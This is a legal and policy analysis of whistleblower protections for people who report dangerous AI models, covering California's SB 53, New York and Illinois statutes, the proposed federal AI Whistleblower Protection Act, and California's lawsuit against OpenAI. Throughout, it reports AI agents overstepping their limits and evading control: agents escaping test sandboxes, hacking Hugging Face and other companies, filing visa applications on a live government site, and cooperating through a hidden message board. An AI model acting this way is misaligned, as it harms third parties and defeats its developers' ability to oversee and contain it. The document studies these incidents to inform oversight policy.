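METR's account is the best independent one, but METR could investigate only because OpenAI invited it. OpenAI set the period METR could examine, excluded its own safeguards from the investigation, and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from the redactions noted in the report.

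### Restricting models without a new statute

The Trump administration could argue that its export controls on Anthropic have already shown it can deal with dangerous models. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department has also run voluntary reviews of top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The administration put similar pressure on Anthropic in October, after the company disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The model had been trying to fill in a practice form that failed to load (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Jay Clayton, head of the administration's AI task force, said officials immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations and prevent a repeat. The task force's leaders also warned AI companies that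 "delayed notification" would "not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

This power gives companies that want government contracts and export licences good reasons to cooperate, but the government would have difficulty compelling a company that refuses. The export controls covered only foreign access, and the task force has no legal powers of its own. Its first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, according to Stan.

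Clayton said that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat", but according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'*, the task force was still only considering mandatory reporting.

LawAI's statement therefore holds up largely because of the word "established". The government has claimed and used power over a frontier model, but neither Congress nor a court has confirmed that the power exists. An engineer cannot rely on that power, because the same tip might get a model banned within a week or never get a reply.

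### How much general law covers

Another objection is that an engineer will rarely have to report a danger alone, because real cases usually also involve a lie, a crime or a broken contract. Curi reports that Scott Kupor, one of the task force's leaders, and other officials believe outside audits and reports to company boards have securities-law consequences that rival traditional oversight.

The idea is presumably that once an auditor has told the board that a safety control failed, the company can no longer tell investors that the control works, so an internal danger would become a matter for the SEC. This could work quite well at a public company that makes specific promises about safety, but it would work badly at a company that promises little or, like Anthropic, warns its investors about nearly everything.

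The incidents known so far do not fit general law very well either, because the main federal hacking law requires intent and the developers apparently intended none of them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, hijacked a German wiki, and were involved in incidents at an Australian Medicare site and US government websites. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left them connected to the internet, as Lau and colleagues reported.

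The public knows about only these incidents, and companies may have concealed others that involved plain fraud. But these are the most realistic cases available. General law dealt with them mostly afterward, through police reports and lawsuits. The prospect of a lawsuit should make developers more careful, though it did not make OpenAI careful enough in July.

### Reports to an agency that cannot give orders

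A better objection is that the engineer may not need an agency with all four powers. The National Transportation Safety Board cannot order an airline to do anything, but it has made flying much safer. CISA could have helped Hugging Face in June without any power over OpenAI, because a potential victim has its own reasons to act on a warning.

Hoefer argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone shares a factual record. The government increasingly seems to agree. The task force has asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. Delo reports that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September on a channel for telling each other about AI incidents, although neither government currently gets the information it would need from its own companies.

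This objection is right that an engineer should not keep quiet just because the agency she writes to cannot issue orders. But CAISI, unlike the Safety Board, cannot demand evidence. If an engineer told CAISI that her company had ignored an alert, CAISI would be in much the same position as METR, which needed the company's permission to look.

METR's investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. They write that this influenced some judgment calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An agency that relies on developers' goodwill would face the same pressure. *'Urgency Is Real'* (Common Dreams, 2026) reported that experts called in September for a new federal investigative agency.

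An agency would also need enough people to read what it receives. OpenAI and other developers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents by early October, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. If companies started sending CAISI every near-miss, it could easily overlook an important letter from an engineer.

### The risk of acting too early

Kupor also argues that the gap may be better than a bad law. In his interview with Curi, he said the worst thing would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and base regulation on it, with unintended consequences. The task force has instead commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on AI risks, including "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

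He has a point about rules that tell developers how to build or test models. A test that Congress wrote into law in 2024 would probably have missed agents cooperating through a hidden message board. An agency under pressure to act on every report could also overreact. Many security researchers thought Commerce overreacted with Fable 5, and it acted without an AI statute.

However, this objection is only a defense of the current situation, in which no agency has jurisdiction. It also applies mainly to the power to order a remedy. An agency could receive a letter, protect the person who wrote it and ask to see the logs without knowing how models will work in 2028. Those powers would have been useful in June 2026, when the immediate problem was that nobody outside OpenAI knew what its staff had seen.

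Waiting also has a drawback, because the task force's recommendations are not due until around February 2027 and Congress would then need time to act on them. Kupor suggested that one result might be to divide AI regulation among existing agencies, which already have expertise in subjects such as pathogens and power grids. Congress would still have to choose an agency to handle a model that has evaded its developer's control but has not yet harmed anyone, because that danger does not belong to any existing industry.

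## State laws that protect reports of catastrophic AI risk

No general federal law protects an engineer's job if she reports a danger that isn't illegal, so she depends mostly on state law. California's laws matter most because OpenAI and Anthropic are both based there. New York and Illinois protect some reports that California does not.

### Who may report what in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects some employees of frontier developers who report a catastrophic risk, even if no law has been broken. This protection applies only to "covered employees", whose jobs involve dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which protects only reports of legal violations.

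| Worker at a frontier developer | Catastrophic risk that breaks no law | Violation of SB 53 or another law |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employee | Protected | Protected |
| Other employee | Not protected | Protected |
| Contractor or outside evaluator | Not protected | Generally not protected |

Nobody knows exactly who is a covered employee. LawAI notes that stealing a model's weights can be a critical safety incident if it causes a loss of property, so anyone who works on information security could claim to be covered. But a court could limit the group to the safety team, or even to the few members who work on catastrophic risks. LawAI expects the wording to cover most people whose work relates to AI safety.

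But suppose the engineer who learned that a model could attack a hospital chain only maintains the test servers and saw the result in the logs. She might not find out whether the law covers her until she has lost her job and sued.

If she is unsure, she should look for a violation of the law. SB 53 created several new ones. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. She can also report a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, for example if it promises to restrict any model that can attack hospitals and then runs one without restrictions.

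The 15-day rule is harder to use because an employee who has seen an incident needs a reason to believe that the company failed to report it, and the state keeps those reports out of public records. LawAI sees one benefit in this, since it gives companies an incentive to tell their staff when they have reported an incident.

A covered employee who reports a danger must have "reasonable cause to believe" that the risk meets the statute's definition of catastrophic and that it creates a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety". Test logs of the model breaking into a copy of a hospital's network would be good evidence of both, but a general feeling that the company is moving too fast would probably not meet either requirement.

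### Which attorney general?

SB 53 names two recipients outside the company, "the Attorney General" and "a federal authority", and defines neither.

"The Attorney General" almost certainly means California's attorney general. Elsewhere, the Act requires "the Attorney General" to report annually to the state Legislature and the governor on covered employees' disclosures, and it lets only "the Attorney General" sue for its civil penalties. California could not assign those duties to a US official. A company could object that those provisions are in the Business and Professions Code, while the whistleblower rules are in the Labor Code. This would matter little, because the US attorney general runs the Justice Department and should count as a federal authority anyway.

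Reports to attorneys general of other states are a bigger problem, because SB 53 does not list those officials as recipients. On 3 August 2026, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 counterparts wrote to OpenAI, demanding that it keep records of the Hugging Face break-in and that no employee suffer for "reporting any unlawful or harmful activities". Their demand covers more than SB 53 does, but a letter cannot give anyone a right to sue. The gap in SB 53 would affect a covered employee in San Francisco who warned the Iowa Attorney General about a dangerous but legal model.

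### What "a federal authority" could mean

There are two arguments against the narrowest reading of "a federal authority", which is an agency with jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risk. First, no such agency exists, so the phrase would protect no reports, and courts try to avoid interpretations that leave part of a statute with no effect. Second, the Act uses the words "with jurisdiction" in its incident reporting rule but not in its whistleblower rule. The incident rule gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury to an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency "with jurisdiction".

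The engineer should therefore be safe writing to the FBI or to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, even though neither could order her employer to switch off the model. Her protection is less certain if she writes to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, because a company might argue that a body with no power to compel anything is not an "authority". The engineer could answer that the Act requires courts to interpret it liberally, in line with its purposes.

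Whether a member of Congress counts is the most difficult case. The engineer's lawyer could argue that:

- The Legislature wrote "authority" here, whereas the general statute protects reports to a "government or law enforcement agency". The different word suggests that the recipient need not be an agency.
- The state may pass covered employees' reports on to the California Legislature, so the Act's drafters had no objection to lawmakers reading them.
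- One of the Act's stated aims is to keep "public authorities" promptly informed of risks, and a congressional committee can subpoena a company's records.

The company's lawyer could reply that:

- The Act's own examples of an authority are agencies that enforce the law or protect public safety.
- The Act says "the federal government" where it means all of it, so "a federal authority" is probably something narrower.
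- An individual senator has no authority over a company. She can ask for documents, but only a committee or the full chamber can demand them.

The engineer has a stronger argument that SB 53 protects her report if she sends it to a congressional committee with subpoena power than if she sends it to a single member. No court appears to have decided the point, and litigating the first case would be expensive. She could also send the report to the state attorney general, which SB 53 clearly protects. But her employer could still fire her over the copy she sent to the senator and claim that this was its only reason.

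SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If the engineer works on a classified Pentagon project, the contract's secrecy terms might override her right to report what she saw.

### Reporting inside the company

A large frontier developer must give covered employees an anonymous way to report internally. It must send the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and any action it has taken in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing in the report.

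The directors' access is probably the most valuable part, because a manager who ignores a warning cannot easily hide it from them. But the schedule is slow. An OpenAI employee who had used the channel on 27 June 2026, the day of the monitoring alert, might not have received her first update until late July, after the attack on Hugging Face was over.

LawAI found that SB 53 sets a stricter test for protection from retaliation than for using the anonymous channel. An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has "reasonable cause" for that belief. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and her job, and have no claim under SB 53.

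Under SB 53, developers must tell covered employees about their rights, either with a workplace notice or in writing each year. Developers also may not make or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. This ban addresses part of what Daniel Kokotajlo faced in 2024, but OpenAI gave him its non-disparagement agreement as he was leaving, and SB 53 does not clearly protect former employees.

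### If the company retaliates

A covered employee who is punished for a report can sue. Once she shows that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove that it would have punished her anyway, as in nuclear workers' cases. The Labor Department investigates nuclear workers' complaints, but an AI engineer may have to pay a lawyer up front. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her legal fees.

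She can also ask for a temporary court order while the case continues. The court must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the rule, and must consider whether the punishment will scare other covered employees into silence. An appeal does not suspend the order. This may be the strongest protection in the Act, because a lawsuit could take years, and without an order she could spend that time looking for work in a small industry.

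California's general whistleblower statute caps the fine for retaliation at $10,000 per violation, and SB 53 did not raise it. That is small for a large frontier developer, which must have more than $500 million in revenue to count as one. The fine for breaking SB 53's transparency rules can reach $1 million per violation for such a company. LawAI notes that the whistleblower's own lawsuit could deter companies more than the retaliation fine. Damages for an engineer who loses shares worth as much as Kokotajlo's $1.7 million could be many times larger than that fine.

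### What the state can do with a report

Covered employees can use the state attorney general's whistleblower hotline. His office refers hotline reports to whichever government body seems appropriate, and SB 53 lets him send covered employees' reports to the Legislature, the governor, state agencies or the federal government.

If a whistleblower's report shows that a large developer broke SB 53's transparency rules, California's attorney general can sue for the civil penalty. The penalty does not apply to smaller frontier developers, even though they must also report critical safety incidents. If the report shows a danger but no violation, SB 53 gives the attorney general no grounds to sue.

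The developers send their incident reports to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. By default, large developers also send it a summary every three months of the catastrophic risks they see in using their own models internally. It must review the incident reports, but LawAI finds that the office has no clear power to make a company change anything.

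The office must also provide a way for members of the public to report critical safety incidents, though it may choose not to review their reports. An engineer could easily send her warning there without realizing that SB 53 does not list the office among the recipients of protected reports. If she alleges a violation, the general statute should cover her because the office is a government agency, but her protection is doubtful if she alleges only a danger. Her best argument would then be that the Act allows the office to pass on covered employees' reports, which implies that it will sometimes receive them.

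The first official figures are not due until January 2027, when the state attorney general must begin reporting each year on the disclosures his office has reviewed, and the Office of Emergency Services on incidents. Both reports will be anonymised, but they should give some idea of how many people have come forward.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's most prominent case against a frontier developer relies on much older laws. State attorney general Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI around the start of October 2026, as CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reported. He sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November.

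IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims by the state. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it develops and tests models, and that it let agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

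Neither claim depends on SB 53's thresholds, which the Hugging Face break-in probably did not reach. SB 53 also has an exclusion for safety evaluations, but it applies only when a model deceives its developer in a test designed to provoke deception. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* therefore overstates the exclusion when it gives it as another reason why OpenAI may not have had to report the break-in.

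According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than the number OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. The state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified. It denies obstructing the investigation and says it has briefed Bonta's office several times.

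The financial penalties could be modest, depending on how the court counts violations. The state seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the two entities would owe $400,000 in total. The total could be much larger if the court counted misleading statements separately. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

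A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter more. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho, interviewed in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), thinks a judge could require better monitoring of agents. He also thinks the suit could produce a fuller account of what happened, because each side can demand evidence from the other. Myrow notes that a settlement before trial could prevent this. She also reports that the Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation since the break-in, though such investigations can take years.

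#### Whether a nuisance claim could fill the gap

The nuisance claim matters more for whistleblowers. If the courts accept it, testing a dangerous model without proper safeguards can be illegal in California even when no AI statute forbids it. The state attorney general would then have grounds to act on many reports that now seem to describe only a danger. Employees outside the covered group could also report the testing as a violation of law. Bonta's suit arguably helps them already, because they can more easily show reasonable cause to believe the testing is illegal when the attorney general has said so in court.

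Courts have disagreed about how far public nuisance law extends. California used it successfully against three companies that had promoted lead paint, and they settled for $305 million in 2019, after almost two decades of litigation. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because it thought the trial court had stretched the law too far. OpenAI will presumably argue that hacking one company's website did not harm a considerable number of people. The state will likely cite the risk to hospitals and power grids, but Bonta cannot yet point to any harm from that risk.

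The suit shows that a state can punish and perhaps reform a developer without a new AI law, but it came four months after the attack, so it does not show that a state can act on a warning in time. If an engineer had called Bonta's hotline on 27 June, his office would have had ten days before OpenAI's hacking tests resumed, and it would probably have spent them trying to understand her report.

### New York and Illinois

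New York and Illinois have frontier AI laws similar to California's (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Workers in both states get their strongest protection from older, more general statutes.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and sets up an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them. It has no whistleblower rules like those in SB 53, so employees must rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which protects reports of danger as well as lawbreaking in every industry. The Illinois Whistleblower Act has done the same since January 2025. Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, adds duties for developers, and an employee who believes her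 company is violating them could report that under the Whistleblower Act.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's section 740 | Illinois Whistleblower Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report a danger that breaks no law | Covered employees | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Employees |
| How serious it must be | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety |
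| What the worker must believe | Reasonable cause | Reasonable belief | Good-faith belief |
| Whom she can tell outside the company | The state attorney general or "a federal authority" | Any public body, including Congress and its members | A government or law enforcement agency |
| Must she try her employer first? | No | Usually | No |

Suppose two engineers on the same team, one in San Francisco and one in New York, conclude from the same logs that a model running unattended could kill ten hospital patients. Section 740 protects the New York engineer if she reports this to a US senator, because it expressly lists members of Congress. SB 53 doesn't protect the California engineer for reporting it to anyone, because ten deaths are below the law's threshold. New York's law generally wouldn't protect him either, because he doesn't work in New York.

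New York's law requires a worker to make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor before she reports to a public body. She can skip this step in some cases, such as when she reasonably believes that there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety, or that her supervisor would destroy the evidence. These exceptions would cover many AI emergencies, but a danger that might materialise in six months is less likely to qualify. A worker worried about such a danger may therefore have to tell her supervisor before the law would protect a report to the government.

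### Are California's limits justified?

Some of SB 53's limits came from political bargaining. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier, tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told KQED that he had worked with the governor on something meaningful "that he would sign". *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) says that tech industry lobbying weakened the law.

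The best argument for SB 53's high threshold is much more convincing for developers' duties than for whistleblower protections. The law was meant to address catastrophes without burdening companies over every defect, and developers have to write frameworks and assess risks. Protecting an engineer who reports a danger to ten people would only require the state to read one more report and the company not to punish her. LawAI calls the threshold of more than fifty deaths unprecedented and notes that New York protects reports of significant harm to a single person.

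Limiting danger reports to covered employees has a better justification. LawAI acknowledges that people who work on these risks are likely to send better-informed reports, and a small state office could struggle with hundreds of guesses from people who have never seen a test result. But the "reasonable cause" requirement already excludes most guesses, so the limit mainly affects people who have good evidence but whose jobs aren't covered, such as an engineer who maintains the test servers.

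SB 53's exclusion of contractors is its hardest limit to defend. LawAI points out that developers often use contractors to attack models and evaluate their safety, so contractors may see a danger before any employee does. The drafters may simply have followed California's Labor Code, which generally protects employees. Retaliation against contractors would also be difficult to prove, because a company can drop them without giving a reason. New York has covered individual contractors since 2022.

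California may soon remove some of these limits. In September 2026, the governor asked for advice on changing the state's AI safety laws in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), including a definition of critical safety incidents that would cover the recent losses of control. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the resulting November report recommends protecting contractors and former employees, and requiring developers to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days.

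The report's most ambitious proposal would let state officials order a developer to halt a model at once if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control of the model. The developer could challenge the order in court, but the order would apply in the meantime. California has no such power today and would need legislation to create it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, would probably be the one to sign them. With that power, the state could stop the model that threatens hospitals before it attacked anyone, even if the company had broken no law. An insider's test logs might provide the compelling evidence officials needed.

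## The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress, would protect an engineer in any state who warns a US senator about a dangerous but legal model. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who chairs the Judiciary Committee, introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The House has a matching bill, H.R. 3460.

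The bill would stop employers from punishing people who report certain problems with AI. It would not regulate the models themselves.

### Who and what the bill covers

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It has no equivalent of SB 53's "covered employee" restriction, so an engineer who only maintains the test servers would qualify, as would a freelancer paid to attack the company's models. The employer can be almost any business, even one that doesn't develop AI.

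These workers could report two kinds of problem. One is an "AI security vulnerability", a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire AI technology at least comparable to the state of the art. This would help an engineer whose company guards its model weights poorly, since poor security is generally not a crime. It would help her less if the weights belonged to a two-year-old model, which might no longer count as state of the art but could still help someone make a pathogen.

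An "AI violation" can be a violation of federal law connected with AI. It can also be a "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The second meaning matters more for safety warnings because it applies even if no law was broken and sets no minimum number of deaths.

Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that whistleblowers would only have to act in good faith and would not have to prove that anyone broke the law. The bill's wording is a little stricter. A worker who turns out to be wrong must have had a reasonable belief, so an honest but unfounded hunch would not be enough.

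The bill bans employers from firing, demoting, threatening, harassing or blacklisting whistleblowers, and it also covers retaliation after the job has ended. Protection for former employees could matter a great deal in an industry with so few employers.

### Whom a worker could tell

The bill would protect reports to:

- "the appropriate regulatory official" or the US attorney general
- a regulatory or law enforcement agency
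- any member or committee of Congress
- a supervisor, or someone else at the company whom the worker reasonably believes can investigate or deal with the problem

It would also protect people who testify or help in an official investigation. An engineer in California would be protected when reporting to a senator, whether or not a senator counts as "a federal authority".

However, the list may leave out CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, because it neither regulates companies nor enforces the law. The bill might not protect an engineer who wrote only to CAISI. She would be safer writing to the FBI or to a member of Congress and suggesting that they consult CAISI.

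The bill does not protect disclosures to journalists or independent safety groups, so it would not have settled the dispute over the three researchers OpenAI suspected of leaking to an outside safety researcher.

### How a retaliation claim would work

If the bill became law, an engineer fired after telling the FBI that her company's model could attack hospitals would have to complain to the Labor Department before she could go to court. This procedure comes from a 2000 law that protects airline workers who report safety problems.

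That law gives workers 90 days to file a complaint. The bill sets no deadline for the complaint, so the 90 days would presumably apply. Legal 500 describes the bill as having a six-year timeframe for claims, but the six years apply only to a later lawsuit. An engineer who relied on the longer figure could miss the 90-day deadline and lose her claim.

The Labor Department then tells the employer about the complaint and has 60 days to investigate. As in nuclear workers' cases, the engineer must show that her report was a "contributing factor" in her firing, which can mean one reason among several. The company must then prove it would have fired her anyway. If it claims she missed deadlines, for example, evidence that it had fired other people who missed theirs would help its case.

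Under the proposed Act, a whistleblower would not have to prove that her manager wanted revenge. The Supreme Court decided this unanimously in *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), a Sarbanes-Oxley case that applied the same test. A manager who fired her because he sincerely thought her letter to the FBI showed poor judgment would still violate the Act.

If the department finds reasonable cause to believe the whistleblower, it can order the company to take her back while the case continues. Either side has 30 days to object and ask for a hearing, but an objection does not suspend the reinstatement. In practice the company might still not take her back, because courts have disagreed about whether a judge can enforce these early orders. In 2006 a federal appeals court threw out a judge's order enforcing an early reinstatement under Sarbanes-Oxley.

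If the Labor Department hasn't issued a final decision after 180 days, the whistleblower can move the case to federal court and ask for a jury, unless she caused the delay in bad faith. If the department rules against her before then, she can only appeal.

#### Two unclear points about court cases

The bill expressly applies the "contributing factor" test to complaints at the Labor Department but, unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, does not repeat it for lawsuits. A company could therefore argue that a whistleblower faces a harder test in court. Congress probably did not intend that, and adding one sentence to the bill would rule out the argument.

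The time limit for suing is also ambiguous. The bill bars a lawsuit more than six years after the retaliation "or" more than three years after the worker knew, or should have known, the important facts. On a literal reading, the worker can't sue once either limit has passed, so an engineer who knew on the day why she was fired would have three years. Gitau and colleagues read the bill as applying whichever limit ends later, which would give her six. Their reading fits better with the bill's absolute limit of ten years, which would otherwise have no purpose, but it would be safer for her to plan on three years.

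#### What she could win

If a whistleblower wins, the remedies must include her job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. How generous this is depends on whether back pay includes shares.

Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. Suppose the engineer earns $280,000 in salary and expects another $280,000 in shares to vest each year. She is out of work for 18 months, so she loses $420,000 in salary and $420,000 in shares that would have vested. Leaving aside interest and legal fees, she could receive:

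| How the court treats the unvested shares | Calculation | Award |
|---|---|---|
| They don't count | 2 × $420,000 | $840,000 |
| They count once, as ordinary damages | 2 × $420,000 + $420,000 | $1,260,000 |
| They count as back pay | 2 × $840,000 | $1,680,000 |

Her real loss is $840,000, so the "double" back pay in the first row only covers it. It would fall short if the shares had risen in value while she was out of work.

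The bill does not specify whether back pay includes equity. Courts have sometimes awarded lost stock options as damages, but they have also called such losses speculative. Gitau and colleagues cite a recent ruling in *Shah v. Skillz* that stock options are not wages, and they want the bill to expressly include equity in back pay.

If the company takes back shares that she has already earned, Gitau and colleagues think she could probably recover them under the present wording. Sayidali and colleagues are less sure and want to add a sentence that expressly lists this as retaliation. OpenAI threatened Daniel Kokotajlo with this, so it would be strange for an AI whistleblower law to leave the question to the courts.

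### No agency would have to act on the report

The bill fully creates only one of the four powers the engineer might need, the power to protect the reporter. The Labor Department could investigate why the company fired her and order it to reinstate her, but it could not investigate the model or make the company change the model.

The bill lists the recipients an employee may safely tell, but it does not require any of them to read her report, reply or investigate. One listed recipient, "the appropriate regulatory official", does not exist for every risk. She can report a dangerous AI medical device to an official at the Food and Drug Administration, but no official fits that description if her concern is that a model used only inside the company may evade control. She would still be protected if she reported that concern to the FBI, because the bill separately lists any law enforcement agency.

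The aviation law goes further by requiring the Labor Department to notify the Federal Aviation Administration when an airline worker complains of retaliation, and to pass on the allegations and the substance of the evidence. The regulator therefore learns of a mechanic's safety concern even if he complained only to get his job back.

The AI bill replaces that rule with a duty to notify the people named in the complaint, including the employer. Keeping the original rule would have made little sense, because the aviation regulator has no use for reports about AI models. But under the bill, the Labor Department could hold the engineer's test logs, with evidence that a model can attack hospitals, and have no duty to show them to anyone who could assess them. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that names an agency to receive the notice, even if it gave that agency no power to restrict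 models.

### The amendments proposed in July 2026

Gitau and colleagues wrote their proposals for two nonprofits, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders at frontier AI companies, and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), a think tank. They want Congress to pass the bill and would prefer a stronger version.

#### "Failure to appropriately respond"

They first propose deleting these words, so that the bill protects reports of a substantial and specific danger. Federal employees already have that protection, and courts have interpreted it for decades. No other federal whistleblower law makes protection depend on whether the employer responded appropriately, and the bill does not define the phrase.

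They argue that a worker would have to prove both the danger and the poor response, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. The first point is somewhat overstated, because the worker needs only a reasonable belief about each. The second point is convincing. If an engineer had written to the FBI on 6 July 2026, the day before OpenAI resumed its hacking tests, the company could have argued that it had just responded by blocking the weaknesses it had found.

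Read strictly, the bill's wording might also fail to protect an employee's first internal warning, the one companies should most want to hear. An engineer who tells her manager about a new danger the day she discovers it is not reporting a failure to respond, because nobody has had a chance to respond yet.

There is a reasonable case for keeping some version of the words. Every frontier model carries some danger, and Congress may have wanted to protect employees who report that a company is ignoring a danger, but not every employee who thinks the technology is too risky. However, the requirement that the danger be "substantial and specific" already excludes many general objections of that kind.

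#### Violations of state law

The only legal violations the bill covers are federal ones, although most laws written for frontier developers are state laws. An engineer who reports that her company is breaking its own safety framework is reporting a violation of California's SB 53. The federal bill would protect her only if she could also point to a federal violation, a security lapse or a specific danger.

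Gitau and colleagues would extend the Act to violations of state laws that relate to AI, and would add state regulators and state attorneys general as recipients of reports. California already protects employees there who report such violations, so the change would matter more to someone who works remotely from a state with weaker laws. Gitau and colleagues acknowledge that a federal remedy tied to violations of state law brings legal complications, but the law for federal employees already covers violations of "any law".

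#### Outside evaluators

Under the bill, METR could not have fired one of its investigators for reporting what she saw at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. But OpenAI does not employ or pay her, so the bill would probably not stop OpenAI from retaliating by cutting off her access or pressing METR to take her off the work.

The proposed amendment would protect anyone who receives access to a non-public AI system or related safety information from a company under a written agreement. It would also bind any company that can influence the person's work through a contract. Gitau and colleagues compare this to federal contractor law, which protects people who don't work for the government directly.

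Their wording may be too broad. It deliberately covers organisations as well as people, so a large business customer with early access to a model could claim whistleblower protection when the developer ends their deal. A version that covered only people who test or audit models would still protect METR's investigators.

#### Agreements that silence people

No contract could take away a worker's rights under the bill, so a company could not enforce a non-disclosure agreement against an engineer for making a protected report. But the company could still, without risk, ask her to sign one that appears to forbid such reports. If she believed it, she would not report, and there would be no retaliation for her to complain about.

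Gitau and colleagues would make the agreement itself illegal if a worker could reasonably understand it to restrict protected reports, as the SEC's Rule 21F-17 does for securities violations. This is perhaps the best supported of their proposals, since FTC officials told government auditors that people had refused to talk to the FTC because of such agreements.

#### Penalties, visas and going public

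The remaining proposals would add protections that the bill lacks:

| Subject | Proposed addition |
|---|---|
| Fines for retaliation | Up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue per violation, or $10,000 for an individual |
| Criminal penalties | Up to one year in prison for deliberate retaliation, or five years if the worker had disclosed a substantial and specific danger |
| Proof | A presumption of retaliation if the punishment comes within 90 days of the report, which the employer can rebut |
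| Visas | Permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while the complaint is pending |
| Colleagues | Protection for people who help someone else report, or who refuse an order they reasonably believe is illegal |
| Public disclosure | Protection for going public when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious |

A company with $5 billion in revenue could owe $50 million for one violation, versus $10,000 under California's general whistleblower statute. The longer prison term would apply to retaliation against nearly everyone who reports a dangerous but legal model, which seems harsh for a manager who made one bad decision.

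The visa proposal addresses the risk that a fired foreign whistleblower may have to leave the country before her case is resolved, a problem that money cannot solve. An engineer on an H-1B work visa usually has up to 60 days after losing her job to find another sponsor, change her status or leave, and the Labor Department has 60 days for its investigation alone.

A right to disclose publicly would be the hardest to get through Congress. Federal employees already have something close to it, though Gitau and colleagues describe a right to go directly to the public as unprecedented in the United States. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled for an air marshal who had told a reporter that his agency was cutting protection on long flights. Extending that right to employees of private companies would still be a large step, because an engineer's evidence may include trade secrets or instructions that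 an attacker could use.

### What employers could object to

The bill covers far more than frontier AI. Its definition of AI includes machine learning techniques in general, and nearly any business can count as an employer. A bank clerk fired for reporting that a loan-scoring program breaks federal lending law could claim double back pay. The bill excludes common products with AI built in, such as word processors, but that exclusion would not cover the loan-scoring program.

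A business group could fairly object that a law inspired by OpenAI and its competitors should not expose every bank and hospital to a new kind of lawsuit. Congress could respond by covering only companies that develop or test advanced models. This narrower law would exclude some useful reports, such as one from a hospital technician who sees an AI system giving dangerous doses, but it would still cover nearly all reports about catastrophic risk.

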